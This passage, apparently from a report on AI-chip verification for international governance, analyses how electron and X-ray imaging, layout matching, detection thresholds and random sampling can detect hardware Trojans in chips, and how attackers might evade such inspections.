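
At Puschner and colleagues' rate, imaging a die of Fiji's size with 16 layers would take about 370,000 microscope hours, or about a month with 500 microscopes. At the rental price of 100 euros an hour that Botero and colleagues give, this would cost 37 million euros, not counting preparation. That is a lot for one chip, but a large state could afford it.

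Using a separate copy for each layer works as well as imaging every layer of a single chip if an altered mask changed every copy. But if someone rewired one layer of just one of the 16 copies, the inspector has only a 1 in 16 chance of imaging the altered layer, because they image only one layer of each copy. An inspector who suspects tampering with individual chips therefore has to image every layer of the same chip.

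Cutting up the die avoids this problem, but each cut destroys a strip of circuit. If a saw removes 30 µm per cut, dividing a Fiji-sized die into a grid of 100 pieces destroys about 2% of its area. A second chip, cut along different lines, can fill most of the gaps if both chips carry the same alterations.

Using multiple beams would not require cuts or extra copies. Baker and colleagues point to machines that write chip masks with 260,000 electron beams each. Imaging with many beams is harder than writing masks, however, because the instrument must also keep apart the electrons that each beam knocks out of the chip. X-ray beams can also work in parallel. *High-speed imaging of microchips*, from analytica-world, describes a multi-beam scan by a team at DESY, the research centre in Hamburg. The scan covered about 80 by 80 µm at a resolution of 95 nm, which is too coarse to identify cells.

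The US intelligence research agency IARPA's goal in its RAVEN programme was a tool that could image and reconstruct all the layers of a 1 cm² chip from the 10 nm node, with up to 13 metal layers, in less than 25 days. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved, imaging 14 layers in that time would require almost 90 microscopes, and a 10 nm chip needs finer images than a 28 nm one. No team appears to have publicly shown that it met the goal.

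### Scanning only part of a chip

A faster approach is to scan the whole die coarsely and then zoom in. *EVHA* describes doing this with an electron microscope, using a first scan just sharp enough to find the targets and a second, high-resolution scan of only those targets. Factories looking for a fault can work this way because electrical tests often show roughly where it is. Fonseca and colleagues note that factories need an answer within about a day.

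An inspector looking for tampering usually has no such clue, and the survey helps only if the alteration is large enough to appear in it. At 250 nm, a survey could show a different arrangement of the broad upper wires. It would not show that two cells had been replaced by cells with the inverse functions, as in the altered Ibex processor core, because the cells' outlines would look the same and their vias are much too small to see.

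The inspector could also choose places for the detailed scan at random. At the 2019 speed, a month of scanning covers twelve circles 40 µm across, or 0.015% of a square centimetre. Scanning 1,000 times faster would raise that to 15%, which would also be the chance of covering an alteration in a single place. The chance of covering at least one altered place would be 28% if there were two and 80% if there were ten. These odds hold only if the attacker cannot predict where the inspector will look, so the inspector should choose the places after receiving the chip.

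Scanning only certain components, as Baker and colleagues propose, would bring the task within reach of a single laboratory. One such component is the hardware security module, which guards the chip's cryptographic keys. If the module covers 0.1 mm², one electron microscope could image it at the 28 nm rate in under four hours per layer, or about two and a half days for 16 layers. The Swiss instrument would have needed 200 days for the same area at its 2019 speed, and would need five days with 40 times as many X-rays.

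Baker and colleagues warn that even a flawless security module could be a decoy that the rest of the chip bypasses, so the Verifier must also confirm that the chip uses it. That means following the module's connections into the rest of the circuit, which may lead across much of the die. They also note that if the firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, is malicious, it could hide from the chip's own checks. They suggest also imaging the memory that holds the firmware, ideally just the part with the first instructions the chip runs.

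Even all of this would miss the Ibex attack, because it replaced two cells in the processor core, outside any security module. An extra circuit outside a security module could also copy data before the module encrypts it. A partial scan can therefore support a claim about the parts it covers, such as "the key storage matches its design", but not the claim that the whole chip is free of Trojans. That may be enough for a narrow agreement if the designers can show that nothing outside the scanned parts can forge a record or leak a secret. This is hard to show for a processor with billions of transistors, but probably much easier for a small, separate supervising chip.

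### Can anyone image a whole advanced chip?

Two publications seem to disagree about whether a whole advanced chip can be imaged without destroying it. Levi and Aeppli (2022) write that they can already use ptychographic X-ray laminography to map the entire interconnect of even the most advanced processors non-destructively, in a process that takes more than a day. Their article's heading says that "no trade secret or hardware trojan can hide" from the technique. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known non-destructive technique can image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers.

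For a whole chip, the numbers support Harack and colleagues. "More than a day" is accurate for a spot 40 µm across, but a square centimetre at that resolution would have taken centuries. Levi and Aeppli themselves call a full scan at the highest resolution impractical and recommend zooming in on an area of interest. Their microscope can reach at most 1.2 by 1.2 cm, less than a quarter of Fiji's die. It would probably reveal a Trojan in the metal wiring of any area it scanned, but a Trojan could go undetected wherever there was no time to scan.

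Speed is a larger obstacle than the number of layers or the size of the features. Harack and colleagues suggest otherwise when they say that inspectors can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger features, but the Swiss scan of the 16 nm chip showed even the two lowest metal layers. A 1,000-fold gain in speed would cut the time to image a whole chip to months. The inspector would still have to thin the die and expose it to a dose that might ruin it. A brighter source does not lower that dose, because the image needs the same number of photons however quickly they arrive.

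They also say it is unclear whether an entire chip can be mapped destructively. At 28 nm, the limit seems to be money, since Puschner and colleagues imaged nearly a square millimetre in a day and a half and the work can easily be split among microscopes. There is much less public evidence for the nodes that AI chips use. DiBattista and colleagues delayered 10 nm chips from the back, but unevenly, and conventional software had difficulty extracting the circuit. A state with a few hundred microscopes could probably image such a die within months if it can remove the layers cleanly enough.

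## How images are matched to a layout and how often the match errs

Software compares images of a chip with the agreed layout and flags places that seem to differ. A person then decides whether each one is a real alteration, a speck of dirt or a fault in the image. The most detailed public evidence on how often this process errs comes from electron microscope images that Puschner and colleagues took of four chips, and from a second analysis of the same images three years later.

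### What counts as a match

An inspected area matches the layout if every feature in the layout appears in the image within a set tolerance and the image shows no extra features. The tolerance has to allow for normal process variation, the small differences in size, shape and position between features made from the same drawing.

Dorschel and colleagues use a tolerance for vias of half the minimum feature spacing. If that spacing is 50 nm, the tolerance is 25 nm, so a via 20 nm from its expected position matches. A via 30 nm away counts as two differences, a missing via and an extra one.

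Layouts usually draw vias as squares. The vias come out round on the chip but still match, because the normal process rounds them. A chip fails if all its wires are thinner than the agreed process allows, even if each wire is in the right place and the cause may be a badly adjusted machine. A cell under a grain of dust counts as uninspected until someone cleans the surface or images another chip. A cell with the wrong function matches if all its visible features are right, so a match may not settle what the circuit does.

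The inspector should set the tolerance before the comparison starts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to widen it to accommodate an unwelcome result or narrow it until an ordinary chip fails.

### Laying the layout over the image

The software first has to locate each cell in the image. Puschner and colleagues read the outline and label of every cell from the layout file. The label gives the cell's type and shows whether it is a filler cell or a working one. They joined the microscope images, which overlapped by 10%, with the stitching program MIST. Because they had photographed the chips from the back, they had to mirror and rotate the coordinates.

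To fit the layout to the slightly trapezoidal images, the team used a perspective transformation, which moves a point (x, y) in the layout to the point (x′, y′) in the image:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The four corners of the chip have eight coordinates in the image, just enough to calculate the eight constants a to h. If g and h are zero, opposite sides of a rectangle stay parallel. Nonzero values of g or h can make one side longer than the opposite side.

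Smaller errors remain inside the image because each seam between two pictures can be slightly off. emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software that the team published with the study, corrects them with a table of offsets. The operator notes how far the cell outlines are from the cells in every fifth picture, and the software interpolates between those points. This correction moves whole neighbourhoods of cells together, so it can't hide a change inside a single cell.

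The software then cuts out a small picture of each cell, with a narrow margin in case the outline is still slightly off, and treats each cell separately from then on. Dorschel and colleagues list earlier methods that compared the transistor areas of whole images directly, chip against chip or chip against layout. Working cell by cell helps because a chip contains many copies of most cells, and the copies should look alike.

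### Checking each cell

Filler cells are easy to check because they have practically no vias, while working cells have vias that show up as bright round spots. The software suppresses noise, keeps only the brightest pixels, and looks for spots of the right size that stand out from their surroundings. If it finds vias where the layout has a filler cell, it flags the cell as a possible addition.

Working cells all have vias, so the software has to check whether each cell is of the right type. It compares the cell's picture with a template, a picture of another cell with the same label. A common measure for this is the correlation between the two pictures:

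r = Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄) / √[Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)<sup>2</sup> · Σ(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄)<sup>2</sup>]

Here a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the brightness values of pixel i in the two pictures, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Suppose the template has four pixels with values 9, 1, 1 and 9. A fainter picture of the same pattern, with values 8, 2, 2 and 8, has a correlation of 1 with the template, the highest possible value. A picture with values 9, 1, 9 and 1 has the same average brightness as the template but a correlation of 0. The correlation therefore depends on the pattern and is not lowered by differences in overall brightness and contrast, which are common in electron microscope images.

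When two types of cell look too similar to tell apart, the software can instead compare masks that contain only the vias. It flags any cell that differs too much from its template.

Puschner and colleagues used the first cell of each type that the software found as the template. A dirty or blurred template would make many good cells look wrong. Even a clean template, if it comes from the inspected chip, shows only that cells with the same label resemble each other. To confirm that they have the shape the designers intended, the inspector has to compare the template with the drawings in the cell library or another source that both sides accept.

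In the last step, a person checks the flagged cells. ChipSuite can show them on screen as it finds them or collect them all in a report.

### A test with 40 planted differences

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the four chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Because the team could not build Trojans into existing chips, Moos altered the layouts instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023).

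Each layout got ten changes at random positions. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public record of the data by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, lists four exchanged filler cells and six exchanged working cells per chip. An early slide in the team's presentation lists six additions and four replacements, but the results in the same presentation agree with the record. In total, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed, or about one in 85,000.

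| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
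| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 differences. The software also raised 517 false alarms, about 93% of the cells it flagged. At one minute per cell, a person could still check every flagged cell in a little over nine hours, much less than the 146 hours of imaging. The university announced that the roughly 500 false alarms came from the three larger nodes, but in the results 360 of them were on the 28 nm chip.

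One false alarm per 6,600 cells is low compared with the roughly one error per 160 metal lines that the best software of Gehrmann and colleagues made when extracting circuits. The two figures measure different things, but comparison unsurprisingly does better, because it starts from a layout that shows what to expect in every cell instead of having to work out what is there.

Feature size explains only part of the result. Relative to its size, the 90 nm chip produced more than ten times as many false alarms as the 65 nm and 40 nm chips combined, even though it has the largest cells. Debris or dust accounts for nearly a third of all alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expect a clean room, a microscope made for imaging chips, and possibly machine learning to improve the results.

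The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates, because each chip had only six replaced cells. At 28 nm the team missed three of the six, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 88% (95% confidence interval). Across the three older nodes the team found all 18 replaced cells, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of 15%.

### What altered layouts can test

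As in the *Chip Scan* test, the comparison works the same way whether the layout file or the chip is changed. The experiment therefore tests preparation, imaging, alignment and comparison under real conditions, including dust and noise.

The success rate of 37 out of 40 is for changes at random positions, and Dorschel and colleagues describe the replacements as random too. A real attacker would try to avoid replacements that are easy to see, so the rate doesn't measure how likely an inspector is to catch an attacker.

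The experiment was also limited to the layer of cells, so it would have missed a change to the wiring alone, and it did not cover changes to doping. A real added cell needs wires, which would give an inspector who images the interconnect a second chance to notice it. But comparing wires is harder than comparing cells. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that on dense chips, noise and distortion can make two neighbouring lines look connected when they are not.

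Studies with real Trojans are closer to what an inspector would face. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* describes a reverse engineering process for chips at 40 nm and below and reports a trial on a design containing experimental Trojans. Such tests cost far more than altering a layout file, which is almost free, because each new set of changes needs a new chip.

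Altered layouts are a good way to check an inspector's work during a real inspection. Before the comparison, a colleague could change 300 randomly chosen cells in a copy of the layout. If the inspector finds all 300, the miss rate for changes of that kind, on that chip and with those images, is below 1% at 95% confidence. The colleague could also plant a separate set of the changes that are hardest to find and measure the miss rate for those. As far as the published work shows, no one has done this on such a scale.

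### Where to set the threshold

The software scores each cell by how much it differs from the image expected from the layout, and flags cells that score above a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer cells for people to check, but more altered cells go undetected.

Suppose that scores average 0 for untouched cells and 5 for altered cells, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results at four thresholds if a person needs one minute per flagged cell, works 2,000 hours a year and always judges correctly. The last column is for a large processor with a billion cells.

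| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms per million cells | Altered cells missed | Checking time per million cells | Checking time for a billion cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 22,750 | 0.1% | 379 hours | 190 years |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 2.3% | 22 hours | 11 years |
| 4 | 0.003% | 32 | 16% | 32 minutes | 530 hours |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.3 | 50% | 17 seconds | 4.8 hours |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 cuts the work by a factor of about 43 and makes misses seven times as common. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cells the attacker has to alter. If the attack requires altering ten cells and the misses are independent, a 50% miss rate leaves a 0.1% chance that all ten go unnoticed. If one altered cell is enough, it has a 16% chance of going unnoticed at a threshold of 4.

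Real scores do not follow a bell curve, because dust, scratches and seams produce a long tail of untouched cells with high scores. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that an inspector can't, in practice, calculate the threshold from a target miss rate, because that would require precise knowledge of the rarest scores. They recommend checking the cells in order, starting with the most suspicious, until time runs out. This finds as many altered cells as the available hours allow, but the inspector still won't know how many are left. Planted differences could help with this, because the inspector can see how far down the list they turn up.

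Thresholds also don't transfer well between laboratories. Gehrmann and colleagues note that electron microscope images vary greatly with the microscope, its detector and settings such as voltage and magnification. In ChipSuite, the operator sets the threshold, starting so low that almost everything triggers an alarm and raising it slowly until most false alarms disappear. This is reasonable in research, but in an inspection, raising the threshold to remove false alarms might also hide a real alteration. It would be safer to tune the software on one part of the chip, freeze the settings, and then run it on the whole chip, including the part used for tuning.

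Reducing both kinds of error at once requires moving the two curves further apart. In the example, if altered cells had an average score of 7 instead of 5, a threshold of 4 would still give 32 false alarms per million cells but would miss only 0.1% of altered cells. Better images or a better scoring method can increase this separation.

### A score based on the positions of vias

Dorschel and colleagues published a new score in March 2026 and tested it on the same images. The score uses only the positions of the vias, so shading, uneven brightness and faint seams matter much less, provided the software finds the vias.

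On the three older chips, a simple brightness threshold was enough to find the vias. The 28 nm images were too noisy for that, so the team gradually lowered the threshold from the brightest level and tracked bright spots as they appeared and merged with their neighbours. A real via appears early and stays separate over a wide range of thresholds, while noise produces spots that soon merge. This method needs no fixed brightness level, but it is more than ten times slower.

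Next, the team worked out a typical pattern of vias for each type of cell. They took 50 examples, aligned them so that as many vias as possible coincided, and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority of the examples. If the software detects a real via in 80% of examples and the errors are independent, the chance that it fails to get a majority among 50 is about two in a million. With only three examples, the chance is about 10%, so someone needs to check the patterns for rare cells. The researchers compared all the patterns with actual cells by eye and had to correct fewer than 10% of the patterns. This is feasible because a library has only hundreds of cell types, and the patterns can be reused for other chips that use the same library.

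To compare two sets of vias A and B, the team used the Jaccard distance:

d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two via patterns is 1 minus the fraction of their combined distinct vias that coincide within the tolerance. In the team's example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 distinct vias between them, of which 12 coincide, so the distance is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. The distance ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no vias in common.

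The largest change is to the rule for raising an alarm. Puschner and colleagues flagged a cell if it fitted its own template badly. The new method flags a cell only if the pattern of another type fits it clearly better. Suppose the layout specifies type L, which has ten vias, and the library also contains type M, which shares eight of them and has two elsewhere. The software misses one of the eight shared vias and mistakes a speck for a via, so it detects nine of L's vias and one spot that belongs to neither type. The distance to L is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18, which might be enough to trigger an alarm under the old rule. The distance to M is 1 − 7/13, or 0.46, so L still fits better and the cell passes. Noise tends to increase the distance to every type, so it seldom changes which one fits best.

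The method is least reliable for cells with few vias. If the software misses one via out of 20, the distance is 0.05, but if it misses one out of two, the distance is 0.5, and at that distance another cell type could easily fit as well. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that a person look at such cells more closely.

The team tested the new score on the 24 replaced working cells but not on the 16 exchanged filler cells, all of which the first study had found.

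| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Found by Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new score missed nothing, and it cut false alarms on the 28 nm chip by almost three quarters. The paper's text states that there were fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its figures show fewer on only two. The 40 nm chip had slightly more, and the score failed badly on the 65 nm chip because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

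Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since they fail for different reasons. Using templates on the 65 nm chip and via patterns on the others would have found all 24 replaced cells with 143 false alarms, whereas the original study found 21 with 496 false alarms. An inspector could make that choice without knowing where the alterations are, because 5,000 alarms on one small chip are a clear sign that the software is not finding vias properly. Reporting only the cells that both methods flag would be riskier, because an altered cell that either method missed would pass.

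The second test was less strict than the first because the 2023 paper had already shown pictures of altered cells, and Moos, who had made the changes, was on the new team. The method has no setting that obviously favours those 24 cells, but a blind test on a new chip would be better evidence.

The matching needs only a laptop. For the 28 nm chip, finding the vias took 20 hours, the rest of the computation took about three, and manual review took two to four. The other chips took between five and ten hours each, including the review. At the 28 nm chip's rate of 62 false alarms per million cells, a processor with a billion cells would produce about 62,000, which would take one person about half a year of work to check at a minute each. At the older method's rate, checking would take nearly two years. A state could manage either, but the cells of a current AI chip are smaller and the rates could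 be worse.

### Cells that look alike

Some cells with different functions look the same in these images, so no threshold can separate them, and neither would sharper images of the same kind. Dorschel and colleagues found cells that look identical, or very nearly so, in all four libraries, and expect the problem to grow at more advanced nodes.

The proposed remedy is a design rule. Before producing the layout, the designers identify the cells that look alike and tell the design software not to use them. The software can build most logic functions from other cells. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, since it remains in the factory's library, but the replacement would be visible because the layout would no longer contain any cell that it resembles. The rule has to exclude every cell in a look-alike group, because any cell left in use would still have a look-alike in the library.

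The team tried the rule on its 28 nm version of the Ibex processor core. It excluded 72 cells, made up of nine types in eight variants each. This increased the chip's area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022%, and its timing delay by 0.047%. The other three libraries have fewer look-alikes, so these increases should be even smaller there. However, Ibex is a small core, and the designers of a fast AI chip may find some cells harder to do without.

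Look-alike cells need to be identified only once per library. Designers with access to the library's drawings can take the via positions from them, without opening a chip. Foundries could prevent the problem by giving each cell in a library a different pattern of vias. Dorschel and colleagues call this the minimum and would prefer larger differences between patterns, so that less precise images are enough.

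An inspector can easily check that a layout follows the rule by searching its list of cells for the forbidden types. The rule doesn't help with chips that already exist, including those in data centres. For these, the inspector would have to report the look-alike cells as undetermined or try to tell them apart by other means, such as images that show doping or electrical tests. Electrical tests are cheaper but offer less assurance.

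## What a sample of inspected chips proves about the rest

A chip that a laboratory has delayered can't go back into a data centre, so the chips in service are never the ones inspected this way. With software, as Bunnie Huang's *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* explains, experts can audit one copy of a program and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes completely if even one digit of the file changes. Users can then check their own copies against the hash just before running them. Chips have no equivalent check, and matching labels don't show that two chips are the same. Huang opened memory cards sold under the same brand and product name and found very different chips inside.

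### The odds of hitting an altered chip

To draw a random sample, an inspector lists every chip in a batch and picks some by chance, so that each chip is equally likely to be chosen. Fifty chips chosen by the manufacturer are not a random sample, however carefully the laboratory examines them. If only one chip has been altered, imaging one layer on each of 16 chips is about as likely to find the alteration as imaging every layer of one chip.

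If a share f of a large batch is altered, a single draw misses the altered chips with probability 1 − f. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance | Chance with 50 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
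| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.5% |

If a small fraction f of the chips has been tampered with, a random sample of about 3/f chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When f is 1%, the sample must contain 299 chips. At the 37 million euros estimated above for imaging one large die, imaging all 299 would cost about 11 billion euros.

If an inspector finds nothing wrong with 299 chips from a batch of 100,000, it is unlikely that 1,000 or more are altered, because a batch like that would pass less than 5% of the time. But a clean result doesn't rule out a smaller number, since a batch with 100 altered chips would pass about 74% of the time.

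The reassurance from a clean sample also depends on what the inspector suspected beforehand. Suppose an inspector sees a 10% chance that someone altered one chip in a hundred, and otherwise expects a clean batch. After 299 clean chips, that chance falls to about 0.55%. If the inspector instead sees a 10% chance that someone altered a single chip out of 100,000, it stays at almost exactly 10% after the same result.

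The formula assumes the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it examines. If it recognizes only a share d of them, f × d replaces f in the formula. Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells on their 28 nm chip. With that success rate and one replaced cell per altered chip, an inspector would need to inspect 598 chips instead of 299.

### What the inference assumes

A clean sample supports a conclusion about the other chips only if four premises hold:

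1. The draw was random.
2. The chips that reached the laboratory are the ones the inspector drew.
3. The batch was complete before the draw and has not changed since.
4. Altered chips are common enough for the draw to hit one.

An attacker who can guess which chips inspectors will take can tamper only with the others. Inspectors make guessing easier if they take spares from a storeroom to avoid shutting down servers. It is safer to number every chip, freeze the list, and only then generate the random numbers that select the sample, though rival states would also have to agree on who generates them.

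Chips that are not on the list are a harder problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the training of large AI models through the chips used for it. The plan includes tracking chips from the factory onwards, so that owners can't secretly build up an unlisted stock. But Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, because the same hardware also runs other work, such as climate models. If an owner may exempt 5% of its chips, it can put all the altered ones in that 5%. It could also hide altered chips by reporting each one as lost when the inspector draws it. A missing chip therefore has to count against the owner, much as Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

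An owner could also send a clean chip in place of the altered one that the inspector selected. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would compare serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the chip. That stops a careless swap, but a manufacturer that colludes with the owner could burn the same number into a second chip. As a cheap alternative for registering chips, Harack and colleagues mention sticking glitter on each one and photographing the pattern. However, the glitter identifies only the package, so someone might still replace the die inside.

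A physical unclonable function would identify the die itself. Flashbots' *ZTEE* describes it as a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations that no factory can reproduce exactly. An inspector could record the responses when a chip is added to the list and check them again before opening the package. A substituted chip would need extra circuitry to imitate the recorded responses, and the laboratory should find that circuitry when it images the die.

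The third premise can fail whether the inspector samples early or late. If the inspector takes the first chips off the production line, the foundry can start altering chips afterwards. If the inspector samples later, someone can still tamper with the remaining chips after the inspection. *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020) attributes this weakness to people checking hardware in one place and using it in another, under different management. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) An attacker can also buy a product, alter it and return it to the seller in its original box, as Bunnie Studios points out.

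The best way to guard against chips being swapped after sampling is to wait until all of them are installed, draw the sample there, and keep watching the rest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that no declared chips leave. Cameras would also make swaps harder, but they don't help with legitimate replacements. If 3% of 100,000 chips fail each year, 3,000 new ones arrive that had no chance of being sampled. The inspector has to treat each delivery as a new batch or keep sampling from all the chips in service.

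Repeated sampling also raises the chance of detecting tampering. If one chip in 1,000 is altered and that share stays the same, destructively inspecting 50 chips a year gives a 5% chance of catching an altered chip in one year and a 39% chance over ten years.

### Altered masks and altered single chips

Careful procedure can support the first three premises, but the fourth depends on the attacker. If an attacker alters the only set of masks, every die normally shares the change, so f is 1 and inspecting one chip is enough if the laboratory recognizes the alteration. If the laboratory misses it half the time and the misses are independent, inspecting five chips gives a 97% chance of finding it. Inspecting more chips doesn't help against look-alike cells, because the laboratory would miss them on every die.

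Sampling is much less likely to detect tampering if someone alters single chips after manufacture, for example by swapping a die during packaging. If the attacker altered *a* chips and the inspector destroys a share *x* of the batch, the probability that the sample contains none of the altered chips is about (1 − *x*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

*TPAD* (2015), a paper on chips that check themselves for Trojans, calculates how much of a batch an inspector must destroy to have a 99% chance of finding an altered chip. With 50 altered chips in a batch of 100,000, the inspector must destroy 8%. With five in 10,000, the same proportion, the figure is 58%, and with only one in 10,000 it is 99%. (The formula gives slightly higher values for the first two cases, about 9% and 60%.) In the last case, the buyer would have 100 chips left and still could not be certain that none was altered.

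A foundry can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes a foundry that makes a second mask and uses it for only part of a batch of smart cards for bank logins. The extra mask costs money, but the attack may be worth far more. The foundry does not need to track which cards it altered, because an attacker can later trigger the Trojan in all of them at once. Finding a few clean cards would then show only that one of the masks was clean.

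A mask for a small chip, such as a processor that supervises an AI chip, holds many copies of the chip's pattern, so an attacker can tamper with a small fraction of the chips by altering one copy. If the mask holds 80 copies and one is altered, one chip in 80 is affected, and a random sample needs 239 chips for a 95% chance of including an affected one. An inspector who knows each chip's position on the mask can instead take one chip from every position. Those 80 chips are certain to include an affected one, provided that the foundry used the same masks throughout and recorded the positions honestly.

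### One altered chip or thousands

Harack and colleagues argue that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so testing dozens of them can't guarantee that nobody put a backdoor in another one.

No two chips are exactly identical, and physical unclonable functions rely on this. An inspector only needs to know that the second chip also matches the layout within the agreed tolerance, but even that is hard to establish without imaging it. Comparing its power use or signal delays with those of the first chip can reveal some Trojans. According to *TPAD*, however, such methods are prone to false alarms because untampered chips also differ from one another. A Trojan whose effect is smaller than those differences would not stand out.

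Inspecting a sample is less useful when an attacker needs to alter only a few chips. Harack and colleagues describe a group of AI chips that share unencrypted data inside a protected boundary. One altered chip could let an outsider into the group and expose large amounts of sensitive data. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and one is altered, destroying 299 to inspect them gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against such an attack by inspecting finished chips.

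They also acknowledge, citing Shavit, that random inspection can constrain attacks that need many altered chips. In Shavit's scheme, each AI chip records a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments. A Prover hiding a forbidden training run has to suppress or falsify these records on every chip it uses. An inspector who draws just one of those chips should find either an incriminating record or signs of tampering.

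The number of chips to inspect follows from the size of the run. Suppose the run needs H operations, each chip performs a operations per day, and the run lasts T days. It then occupies at least H/(aT) of the owner's C chips. If a chip makes r records per day on average, the chance that it makes at least one during the run is 1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>. For monthly inspections of a month-long run, the share of chips that would give the run away is

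f = H/(aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>)

A run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. If each of those chips makes a record every ten days on average, 95% of them will hold at least one, so f is about 3.6%. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year are enough for a 90% chance of catching such a run. A record made before the run passes the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

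Smaller runs are much harder to catch. To catch one the size of GPT-3's, an OpenAI language model from 2020, the inspector would have to examine 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year. The Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspector then has more chances to sample each chip. Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, making it harder to detect in any one owner's stock. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one batch. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take some 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021.

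Those inspectors would read records and look for physical damage, which is much cheaper than delayering. Their checks should catch an owner who broke into a chip to disable its records, but a Trojan built in at the foundry leaves no damage, so finding one requires imaging the die. Imaging 771 large dies a year at 37 million euros each would cost nearly 29 billion euros.

Sampling therefore tends to protect the Verifier better than the Prover. The Verifier fears false records, and the Prover would need thousands of chips producing them to hide a large run, whereas one chip may be enough to cause the leak that the Prover fears. But the Prover might need to alter far fewer chips if it tampered with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that each direct a group of AI chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a malicious CPU could give unrecorded instructions to unaltered AI chips, so the inspector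 would have to sample CPUs as a separate batch.

System designers can make single-chip attacks harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. To falsify a result, an attacker would then have to alter several devices in a coordinated way. Comparing results does not stop leaks, since a device can give the right answer and still copy the data.

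### If every chip could be imaged and still used

If inspectors could image every chip without damaging it, they would not need to infer anything from a sample, and a rare alteration would be as easy to find as a common one. Suppose a lot of 100,000 chips contains one altered chip, and the laboratory recognizes the alteration half the time when it examines that chip. Destructively inspecting 299 chips gives a 0.15% chance of finding it, while imaging all 100,000 gives a 50% chance.

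At the false alarm rate that Dorschel and colleagues had on the 28 nm chip, though, a person would need about half a year to check the alarms from one large processor, so checking 100,000 processors would take about 50,000 working years.

Faster methods can test every chip, but they detect only large changes. Ashok and colleagues placed a diamond that responds to magnetic fields on a running chip and photographed the diamond's glow, which maps the currents in the wiring below. Software then sorted the maps into groups without labels showing which chips were altered. Each image took one to five minutes and covered about 4 by 4 mm, so a die the size of Fiji's would need around 40 images, which would take a little over three hours at five minutes each. The smallest Trojan the team could detect had a trigger circuit that took up 0.5% of the logic, which would be five million cells on a processor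 with a billion. The team used reprogrammable chips as stand-ins for altered ones and removed the packaging above the die, so they have not shown that the method works on intact processors.

Huang proposes combining infrared photographs with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan might fake the correct test answers, but it would need extra circuitry. If the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into its answer, that circuitry should become large enough to show up in the photograph. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm, where the extra circuitry would change several square micrometres of the chip. Newer nodes would need more bits, and the designers might also have to stop an attacker from scattering the extra gates across the chip.

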